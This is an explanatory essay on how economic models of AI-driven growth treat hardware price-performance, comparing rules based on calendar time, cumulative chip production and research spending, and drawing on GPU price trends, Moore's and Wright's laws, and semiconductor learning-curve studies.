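# What drives computing power per dollar in AI growth models: calendar time, cumulative chip production or research spending

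## What hardware price-performance is and why AI growth models need a rule for it

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that each dollar spent on computing hardware buys. It has been rising since the 1940s. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, quotes an estimate of tenfold growth every 7.7 years for general-purpose processors.

Economists who model AI-driven growth need to know how fast computing power per dollar will keep rising, because computation is the main input to AI in their models. More computation trains more capable systems, which take over more of the work people do. Output then rises, and part of the extra output buys more computation. To calculate how much more, the modeller has to specify how much computation a dollar will buy in, say, 2030 or 2040. The rule could be a steady yearly rate of improvement, a power law in the total number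 of chips made so far, or a return on research spending.

### Computation, cost and price

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Price-performance (H) is FLOP per dollar of hardware.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates H for the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia and the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP over a year of running continuously at full speed. Dividing by the price gives 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar. Multiplying that by the chip's years of service gives the lifetime total per dollar. As long as chip lifespans stay about the same, the yearly and lifetime figures grow at the same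 rate.

The inverse, 1/H, is what the buyer pays per FLOP. For AI chips, this is far more than the maker spends on production. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to memory and only $900 to the silicon that does the arithmetic. The B200, a successor to the H100, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of about 80%. Not all of that margin is profit, because Epoch AI's production cost excludes research, software and networking.

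This matters for any rule about H, because price and production cost can move separately. If Nvidia halved its production cost and kept its price, H would not change. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the B200 would sell for $12,800, and H would rise about 2.7-fold from a starting price of $35,000 without any technical progress. Modellers need the price, since that is what a budget has to cover, but the engineering explanations for the rules are mostly about production cost.

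H is also narrower than the price of AI, which depends on software as well as hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier language models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That is far faster than any hardware improvement reported below, so better software must account for much of the difference.

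### From a budget to computation

A model turns a hardware budget into computation with one multiplication:

$10 billion × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar = 10^28 FLOP per year.

*GATE* then adds each year's purchases to the stock of chips already running and writes off about 30% of that stock a year. Better software speeds up every chip in the stock, whereas a rise in H benefits only later purchases.

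Now keep the budget at $10 billion and let ten years pass. With continuous growth of 25% a year, H ends up e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as high. With 50% it ends up e^5 ≈ 148 times as high. The same money buys 12 times as much computation in the second case as in the first. (Published figures usually compound once a year instead. On that convention 25% and 50% give factors of 9.3 and 58, and the gap is about six.)

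How much a factor of 12 matters depends on how the model links computation to automation. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, from a threshold up to full automation. If, for illustration, that range spans five factors of ten, a twelvefold difference in the computation behind the largest training run is worth about a fifth of the tasks that remained to be automated at the threshold. The difference is also self-reinforcing, because automation raises output, which pays for more chips.

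### Three rules for H

The calendar-time rule is the simplest:

H = H₀ · e^(mt)

H₀ is price-performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the yearly growth rate. H doubles every 0.693/m years. The equation has no term for production or spending. The rule generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015) state the general version in *How predictable is technological progress?*, where the costs of many technologies fall exponentially, each at its own rate, with random shocks.

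The production rule puts output where the calendar was:

H = H₀ · (Z/Z₀)^w

Z is cumulative production, everything made to date, and Z₀ is its starting value. The exponent w sets how strongly H responds to Z. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the name Wright's law only for this hypothesis, that cost falls as a power of cumulative production.

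Engineers more often quote a learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of Z. Doubling Z multiplies H by 2^w and the cost of a FLOP by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). With w = 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. The value of w depends on the unit of Z, so the unit needs stating. Because chips have become more powerful, cumulative production has grown faster in FLOP of capacity than in number of chips, so the same history of H yields a smaller w if Z counts FLOP.

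The R&D rule describes the growth rate of H rather than its level:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

Here I is research spending on hardware, and θ (theta) sets how much progress a given amount of research yields to begin with. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly growth responds to spending. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent φ (phi) sets how past progress affects growth. When φ is positive, progress gets harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. With φ = 0.2, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate from a fixed budget by 13%. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. *GATE* uses this rule, in a form that goes back to Jones's 1995 growth model. With φ at zero and a constant research budget, the growth rate is constant and the equation becomes the calendar-time rule.

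### Measured trends

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). This was close to the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed in her 2020 report on biological anchors, which forecast when AI training would become affordable. GPUs common in machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had simply started buying better chips. The best GPU of each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

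A single trend line can hide a change in the growth rate. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took the same 470 GPUs and let the slope change in 2015, a year they chose to space their periods evenly. Their slopes imply that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years after it, with a range of roughly 2.7 to 6 years for the later figure. Progress slowed far more for ordinary processors, whose average rate after 2015 implies a doubling time of over 20 years, although one of the four benchmarks, on which costs rose, lowers that average.

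Extrapolating the slowdown from that point would have produced a poor forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

| Chips | Years | Doubling time (years) | Continuous rate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, one trend | 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 0.28 |
| Same GPUs, before the bend | 2006–2015 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
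| Same GPUs, after the bend | from 2015 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 0.40 |

The last row uses a different kind of measurement. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The fitted trend is fragile because it covers only twelve quarters and includes one jump. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year.

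Such figures depend partly on the choice of number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Moving from 32 bits to 8 therefore raises the operations per second about fourfold, even if the chip is otherwise no better. According to the same overview, the H100 of 2022 provides 17 times the computation per dollar of Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which works out at a doubling every year and a half. Yet the overview puts the long-run doubling time at about 2.5 years. Number formats probably explain a good part of the difference, since the H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic.

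To remove this effect, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* instead counts only 32-bit performance, which leaves out the formats that AI developers now mostly use. A forecaster who starts from raw operations has to allow for the gain from smaller formats ending, because formats that have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits can't shrink much further.

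FLOP per dollar counts only peak operations, so it also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The P100 launched at $5,700 and the H100 at $34,000, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also finds that better performance has generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. Measured price-performance depends on which price is used. In an earlier series, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight. The current series uses the price of the chip module alone, around the time it began shipping in volume. Each chip then keeps that price, except for the H100 line, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The series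 otherwise leaves out later discounts and mark-ups during shortages. Almost all measured progress therefore has to come from buyers switching to newer models, which is one reason the series moves in jumps.

Measured H also depends on whether chips are valued at cost or at market price. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but it values Nvidia's chips at the market price, which includes Nvidia's margin. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e had 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 by this measure, and part of that lead comes from counting a margin for Nvidia but not for Google. If spending shifted from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured H would rise even if neither company's chips had improved.

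### If buyers triple their orders

In the same sales data, quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024, while performance per dollar barely changed. Over the next six quarters, quarterly spending a little more than doubled, to $60 billion, and performance per dollar also more than doubled. The heavy purchases may have led to this improvement after a delay, or it may have come from a new chip generation that would have arrived at the same time anyway, or from research that Nvidia had paid for years before.

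The rules differ on how higher or lower chip orders would affect the price of computation. If AI buyers triple their orders, computation gets cheaper sooner under the production rule but not under the calendar-time rule. Under the R&D rule, the effect depends on whether the extra sales lead to more research.

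## The case that price-performance improves at a steady rate each year

The calendar-time rule goes back to *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a magazine article by Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore described a trade-off in circuit size. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But bigger circuits are more likely to contain a fault, and beyond a certain size the losses from scrapped circuits outweigh the saving. At any date, then, one size of circuit has the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that size was about 50 components. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

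Moore had little evidence for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time from one year to two.

Moore's cost figure for 1970 assumed that manufacturers could make the larger circuits in at least moderate quantities, and he thought that raising the share of working circuits would take only engineering effort. His 1965 article therefore discussed both production and research, although the year was the only variable in his forecast.

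### From components per chip to a general rule

Components per chip and FLOP per dollar can grow at different rates. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or more cores without making a chip faster, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of hardware's role in AI forecasts. In ordinary processors, speed grew about as fast as transistor counts until about 2005, then more slowly.

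Researchers later found exponential trends in technologies that have little to do with chips. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Basnet and Magee report rates of 3% to 65% a year across 28 technologies.

Some technologies don't get cheaper at all. Farmer and Lafond compare three sources of electricity. Solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Coal shows no long-term price trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Since the rate can be zero or negative, the general rule doesn't give a value of m for AI chips, and forecasters have to estimate it from the chips' own price history.

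### AI forecasts that use the rule

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors multiplied the budget for the largest training run by FLOP per dollar and by a factor for better algorithms. It assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years at first and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which would take 50 years at that rate, so growth has to start slowing well before 2070.

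Cotra acknowledged that this was probably the least informed part of her model. She expected prices to keep falling partly because of production and research, even though the formula contained neither. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her argument that if chip designs stop changing, makers can spread the research cost of each design over more years and benefit from economies of scale.

Any long extrapolation needs a ceiling of this kind. *GATE* sets one at 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times its starting value. It multiplies the estimated physical limit on operations per joule by the number of joules a dollar buys, then spreads the result over ten years. This implies an energy price of one cent per kilowatt-hour. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the average electricity price closer to 20 cents, which would make the ceiling about 20 times lower. With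 m at 0.28, H would reach the higher ceiling in about 41 years and the lower one in about 30.

Several recent forecasts also take the growth of H as given. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware numbers for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean extrapolates a trend from Epoch AI in which performance per unit of chip area improves 1.35-fold a year, and multiplies it by a separate forecast that chip production grows 1.65-fold a year. Dean's estimate of the cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, so performance per dollar also improves 1.35-fold a year.

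In Dean's forecast, higher production never makes chips improve faster, but automated research does so slightly, raising the average chip of 2027 to 2.4 times the H100's performance per area instead of 2.2 times. Dean keeps the effect small because chips are getting harder to improve and AI companies will probably direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading systems has grown 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar has grown about 1.32-fold a year. If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion. Epoch AI uses the same range of values for H in a scenario with about 10 notable AI models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and in one with about 80. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* varies how long the price trend lasts across its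 scenarios. It mentions that AI might speed up hardware progress, but bases its estimates on incremental advances.

Models built around automated research are the exception. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, which split hardware research into tasks that AI gradually takes over.

The continuous annual growth rates in Cotra's report, Dean's forecast and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* all lie between 0.27 and 0.30. Because the forecasts draw on overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. All three rates are well below the 0.40 that Epoch AI measured for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. Over ten years, a rate of 0.28 multiplies H by 16 and a rate of 0.40 multiplies it by 55.

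### Reasons to tie H to the date

An advantage of the calendar-time rule is that its input, the date, doesn't have to be forecast. Under the production rule, forecasting H for 2036 requires forecasting chip production up to 2036, which is hard. Dean expects growth in chip production to drop from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI chips run into limits on wafer supply. With a learning rate of 20%, ten years of cumulative production growing at the faster pace would raise H fivefold, while ten years at the slower pace would raise it only twofold. The calendar-time rule avoids this uncertainty only by assuming that H doesn't depend on production. If H does depend on it, the forecast's error bars leave out a real source of uncertainty.

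The rule also needs less data. Epoch AI starts its series for AI chips in 2023 because earlier sales data are sparse, but its GPU price data go back to 2006. Farmer and Lafond needed little more than 33 years of prices to make a forecast for solar modules. In their version of the rule, each year's log price equals the previous year's plus a constant trend and a random shock, so shocks accumulate and the forecast starts from the latest price, even if that is far from the old trend line. Solar prices had fallen about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15% in a typical year. From this, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

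*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) provides the broadest evidence that time is the right variable. The researchers fitted the performance of 28 technologies first to time and then to the number of patents, a measure of inventive effort. The fit to time had an r² (the share of variation that the fit accounts for) above 0.7 for every technology, while the fit to patents had an r² below 0.5 for nine of them. In a 2014 version of the work, Magee and colleagues found that performance rose exponentially even in technologies where patenting did not. They concluded that the calendar-time rule better describes a succession of new designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory.

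AI chips are a succession of new designs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 performs about 200 times as well as its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Still, the test is too weak to fully support the conclusion. An r² of 0.7 is easy to reach for anything that rises for decades. Even if a smooth series' growth rate halves midway, a straight line on a log scale fits it with an r² of 0.97. Patents are also a poor substitute for production data. Magee and colleagues had production and revenue data only for integrated circuits, so for the other 27 technologies they compared time with patenting and did not test the production rule.

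Computing has also kept improving through several changes of technique, from mechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When the speed of ordinary processors stalled, AI developers moved to GPUs. This history is a good reason not to forecast a halt just because one technique is running out, but a weaker reason to expect the same rate afterwards. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, doubling times shrink over the long run in all six trends studied. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 series containing 18 plateaus, with periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average. AI Impacts chose cases that illustrate stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common plateaus are.

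Coyle and Hampton found that GPU price-performance grew 33% a year before 2015 and 19% a year after it, but the underlying rate could still have been steady. If yearly shocks to GPU prices were as large as those to solar prices, the difference between a nine-year average and a six-year average would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 14-point difference could be chance.

### Why progress might be exponential in time

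To explain the steady rate, Basnet and Magee propose a model in which inventors in every field combine pairs of ideas from one shared pool. Each idea gets one chance per time step to combine with another, so a pool of N ideas allows N/2 attempts. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool grows by an eighth per step, a continuous rate of about 12%. Eventually the possible combinations run out unless science supplies new basic ideas, and better instruments in turn help science find them.

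How quickly a particular technology benefits depends on its design:

growth rate of performance = (A/d) × growth rate of the pool

A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in a design parameter, such as transistor size. The other parameter, d, is the number of components that a change to one component affects. With d = 3, an idea that improves one component often makes another worse, and the technology improves a third as fast as with d = 1.

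On this account, the date stands for the growth of knowledge outside the chip industry, and the equation includes neither chip sales nor the industry's research budget. But the exponential growth comes from assuming that inventors make 100 times as many attempts per step when the pool of knowledge is 100 times as large. If people have to make those attempts, the number of inventors, or the number of attempts each of them makes, has to grow exponentially too. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) acknowledge in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that the time trend includes improvements from larger-scale production.

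### Research budgets and industry roadmaps

The main objection to the rule is that the industry kept the rate steady by doing ever more research. Research effort per doubling of transistor counts has grown nearly twentyfold over half a century, according to work by Bloom and colleagues cited in an OECD book. If that effort had stayed constant, progress would presumably have slowed.

A related explanation is that chipmakers planned for a steady rate and then spent whatever was needed to meet it. The American industry association drew up a national roadmap in 1992, and an international one replaced it in the late 1990s and ran until 2016. The roadmaps listed, year by year, how small transistors should become and what equipment and materials that would require. A new generation of chips needs lithography machines, chemicals and design software to be ready together, so a shared schedule is useful.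 A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes early and loses the order if it finishes late, which gives each company a reason to set its research budget to hit the common date.

Roadmaps can explain why progress in chips was so regular, but they can't be the origin of the trend. Moore's five data points predate the first roadmap by about three decades. Chipmakers may have planned around his forecast informally before 1992, but that can't explain the progress that came before the forecast. Technologies such as electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging also show exponential trends without a comparable roadmap. The roadmap ended in 2016, at roughly the same time as the bend in GPU prices, but the data leave the date of that bend uncertain, and growth has since picked up without a roadmap.

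If companies did set their budgets to meet a schedule, research spending rose because progress was getting harder. The trend would then survive small setbacks, because companies would spend more to catch up. It would end when the schedule required more research than chip sales could pay for.

### When a forecaster can ignore the cause

Forecasters can reply that they don't need to know why price-performance improves. Farmer and Lafond argue that long-term cost trends are consistent enough to extrapolate without knowing the details of each technology, although they expect data on production and research to improve the forecasts. The reply is sound as long as the underlying causes keep growing as they did when the forecaster measured the trend.

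The calendar-time rule fails when growth in research spending or cumulative chip production changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the R&D rule is true with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, and that computing power per dollar (H) grows at 28% a year, compounded continuously. Research spending then has to grow by about 11% a year to keep H growing at that rate. If spending stops growing, H rises 9-fold in ten years and 43-fold in 20, whereas the calendar-time rule predicts 16-fold and 270-fold. A forecaster with only a price series would see the slowdown as it happened but couldn't have predicted it, even with advance notice of the budget freeze.

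Chip production and the research funded by chip sales are now growing unusually fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing even faster in 2023. If either production or sales-funded research drives H, a rate fitted to data from 2006 to 2021 is too low for this period and may be too high for later years.

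This matters less for the next two or three years, because chipmakers have already designed most of the chips they will sell. Dean could check the extrapolation to 2027 against Nvidia's reported plans. But models of AI-driven growth run for decades, and a modeller who holds m fixed throughout assumes that extra spending on chips and research has no effect on the price of computation.

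## The case that price-performance follows cumulative production

Under the production rule, extra spending on chips lowers the price of computation, because manufacturers get better at making chips as they produce more of them. The idea comes from aircraft factories.

### From aircraft to a theory of learning

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an aeroplane depended on its place in the production sequence. With both axes logarithmic, the graphs looked like straight lines, which means cost fell as a power of the number built. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright's data were limited to fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

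The airframe industry came to use what RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls the eighty per cent curve, or minus one-third curve. On this curve, cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −1/3, so each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−1/3) = 0.79, a learning rate of about 20%.

The formula has two versions. One, which GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation* associates with Wright, describes the average cost of all units made so far. Suppose the first ten units cost an average of $100 and doubling production lowers this average by 10%. The first twenty then average $90, so the second ten average $80. In the other version, each doubling would lower the cost of the latest unit by 10%. Over long production runs both versions have the same exponent, but forecasting the cost of the next chip requires the cost of the latest unit.

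Wright attributed the fall in cost to workers becoming more proficient and facing fewer design changes, to machine setup time being spread over more aeroplanes, and to better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina notes how closely these reasons match Adam Smith's explanation of why a pin factory is productive, which depends on how many pins it makes per day and not on how many it has ever made. Thompson (2012) says in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

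The theory came later, and Irwin and Klenow (1994) trace it to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* in their own paper, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. Arrow thought that people learn by solving problems and soon stop learning from repeating the same task. Lasting progress therefore requires new problems, which he assumed new machines would provide. He measured experience by cumulative investment, meaning all the machines built to date. In his model, each machine is as good as the knowledge available when it was built allows. AI chips are machines in this sense, so the total number bought so far is close to his measure of experience.

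Business consultants then extended the claim to overall cost. Henderson explains in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that Boston Consulting Group coined the term "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish the behaviour of overall cost from the known fall in labour hours, which was typically 10% to 15% per doubling of cumulative production. Overall cost also depends on design, materials, scale and research. The production rule is an experience curve in this sense, so evidence of factory-floor learning supports only part of it.

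### What a chip factory learns

A factory makes many copies of a chip on one silicon wafer, and some of them don't work. The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it, so a higher yield (the share that works) makes each working chip cheaper even if the wafer costs the same.

Irwin and Klenow report that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that this can fall below 10% with experience. The same wafer then provides nine times as many usable chips. Yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one common memory chip in 1982.

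Production raises yield because engineers learn from the faults in each batch. They trace the faults to a machine setting, a source of dirt or a flaw in a photomask (the stencil for the circuit pattern), correct it and check the next batch. Plants can also share what they learn. IBM's engineers compared yield losses at their plants in Sindelfingen and Burlington and adopted each other's fixes.

Engineers can also shorten processing steps and reduce the time machines stand idle, so the same equipment handles more wafers. This matters a great deal when a new factory costs about $20 billion (Bown and Wang 2024).

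This learning isn't automatic. Irwin and Klenow concede that it may also require monitoring by managers, and an engineer who spends a month looking for defects is doing something close to research. Yield gains are also limited, because once 90% of chips work, perfecting the process can lower the cost per working chip by only another tenth. This kind of learning can keep reducing costs for decades only if it starts again with each new process.

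### Learning and scale

A factory that makes more wafers per year has a lower cost per wafer even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a company writes off a $20 billion factory over five years, at $4 billion a year. The building and equipment cost $16,000 per wafer if the factory makes 250,000 wafers a year, and $8,000 if it makes 500,000. If orders then fall back to 250,000, the cost returns to $16,000, but engineers who have learned to avoid a defect still know how to avoid it.

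The production rule implies that every gain in price-performance is permanent, because cumulative production can't fall. If part of the past improvement came from scale, the rule will overestimate price-performance after a drop in orders. The distinction between scale and experience matters less while orders keep growing, because both then reduce costs.

The effect of cumulative output is also hard to isolate in data. Mishina explains that cumulative output is the sum of past output, so in a growing industry it rises along with current output, and a regression can barely separate their effects. In a 1992 study of memory chips that Irwin and Klenow cite, Gruber found no significant learning in the most common type once he included current output and time.

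### Memory chips, 1974–1992

Before Irwin and Klenow's study, the usual estimate was that chip costs fell 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. They traced this figure back through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a Commerce Department calculation. The calculation compared average prices with American output from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for nothing else.

Their own data were much better. They had quarterly prices and shipments for seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip, from 32 firms. DRAM chips of the same generation are nearly identical whoever makes them, so differences in quality don't distort the comparison.

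They had no data on costs, however, and price can fall without any learning. The first firm to sell a new generation has a monopoly and charges accordingly, and competitors then arrive. Irwin and Klenow therefore inferred cost from price with a standard model of competition:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when price falls by 1%. In this model a monopolist charges 2.25 times its marginal cost, while each of ten equal competitors charges only 1.06 times. The price would more than halve as competitors entered, even if the cost of making a chip stayed the same. (Marginal cost here is net of future savings, since making a chip today also makes later ones cheaper.)

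Next they estimated how cost fell with experience, defined as

experience = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad.

If α and γ are zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are one, every chip teaches every firm equally.

The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across chips. It hardly changed when Irwin and Klenow varied their assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. In their more precise estimates, α averaged 0.28 and γ 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from another firm's. It made no difference whether the other firm was in the same country. But other firms together had usually made more than three times as many chips as the firm itself, so they contributed more to a typical firm's experience than its own production did. A model of the whole industry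 can therefore reasonably use one industry-wide total, as the production rule does.

The estimates are less reliable for individual generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. They also had no data on research done after production began, so some of what they measured as learning may come from research. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several products, and found that the effects were larger at the start of a chip's life.

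### Made-to-order chips, 2004–2019

Nvidia designs its AI chips and pays foundries, factories that make chips for other companies, to produce them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies this part of the industry using 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the price, quantity and characteristics of wafers ordered between 2004 and 2019. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the figures here come from the 2026 revision. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for chip designers. It identifies foundries only by country, so the researchers treat each country as a single firm.

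They estimated the learning rate three times, counting more kinds of output as experience each time.

| Output counted as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output in one technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output in other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output in the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

All three estimates come from the same prices, but a doubling refers to a different total in each row, so a higher rate doesn't mean that prices fell faster. A new foundry's own output can double several times in a year while world output barely rises. The same fall in price is then much larger per doubling of world output than per doubling of the foundry's.

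In the last row, a wafer made abroad counts as 0.14 of a wafer made by the foundry itself, and a wafer of another technology counts as 0.18. The evidence for learning across borders comes mostly from prices at entry. When Chinese foundries began to sell chips with 90-nanometre features, they charged much less than the earlier foundries in Taiwan and Japan, and their prices then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues interpret the low starting prices as a sign that the Chinese foundries had benefited from the leaders' experience.

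They controlled for wages, quality and each country's average level of subsidy, but they can't rule out extra subsidies in the early stage of production. Such subsidies would have to be widespread to explain the low entry prices, since followers in other countries also entered below the leaders' prices. A bigger problem for the production rule is that later entrants can buy better equipment. Goldberg and colleagues accept that their cross-border effect may include improvements in suppliers' lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. If those improvements came from the suppliers' research, part of the estimated effect of production is a return to research.

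### Does experience carry over to the next generation?

The main objection to applying these results to AI is that they measure learning about how to make a given kind of chip, whereas FLOP per dollar has grown mostly through new kinds of chip.

At a 20% learning rate, doubling cumulative production would save $180 of the $900 that the silicon in Nvidia's B200 costs, or about half a percent of the chip's $35,000 selling price. By contrast, Nvidia's GB300 provides about 36 times as much performance per inflation-adjusted dollar as its P100 of 2016, a gain that came with new designs and manufacturing processes. Capacity per memory chip also rose 4,096-fold between the first and last generations in Irwin and Klenow's data, but their learning rates exclude this gain because they track the price of a chip within each generation.

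Irwin and Klenow also tested whether experience with one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of making the next. The effect was economically important in only two of seven cases, and they found none for the last two generations, the 4-megabit and 16-megabit chips. Seven firms with no experience of making DRAM entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation, while five experienced firms left.

Defenders of the production rule can answer with Goldberg and colleagues' finding that making a wafer with another technology adds 0.18 times as much experience as making one with the same technology. A foundry that has made ten million wafers with older processes therefore starts a new process with the equivalent of 1.8 million wafers' experience, a large head start over a newcomer. People in the industry similarly report that accumulated experience made the newest processes easier to manufacture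 at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that dominates the market for advanced chips.

This is only a partial answer, because Goldberg and colleagues' model gives each technology its own base cost, and experience then raises or lowers the cost of a wafer from that level. The estimate therefore shows that earlier experience makes a new process cheaper to run, but not that producing more chips led to the invention of the process or increased the FLOP per wafer.

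A fuller reply covers the whole industry. Large orders for one generation of chips give chipmakers the money and confidence to build a $20 billion factory for the next. Engineers who have struggled with one process know which problems they have to solve in the next, and equipment makers learn from all their customers. This resembles Arrow's account, in which new machines keep providing new problems. Cumulative production is then a proxy for everything that accompanies a growing chip industry, including its research.

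The fuller reply makes the rule more plausible over decades but less reliable when circumstances change. If sales lead to progress mainly by paying for research, a surge in chip sales should reduce costs only if companies spend the extra revenue on research, and a government could speed up progress by funding research without buying chips. It would also be a mistake to estimate the rule's exponent, w, from learning rates measured in factories.

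### Chips, wafers, transistors or FLOP

The rule gives no forecast until the modeller decides what to count. In Dean's forecast, the chip area produced grows 1.65-fold a year and performance, whether per unit of area or per dollar, grows 1.35-fold, so the computing capacity produced grows 1.65 × 1.35 = 2.23-fold. If these rates have held for long enough, cumulative totals grow at the same rates as yearly production, and the exponent is the growth rate of H divided by the growth rate of the total:

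| Unit of experience | Growth per year | w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 1.65-fold | 0.60 | 34% |
| FLOP of capacity | 2.23-fold | 0.37 | 23% |

The two rows describe the same path for H and would forecast the same future if the growth rates continued. A learning rate estimated with production counted in one unit is wrong for production counted in another. For example, using 34% with production counted in FLOP would raise the forecast growth of H from 1.35-fold to 1.62-fold a year. Counting transistors would normally give an exponent between those in the two rows, since transistors per unit of area also rise, though more slowly than FLOP.

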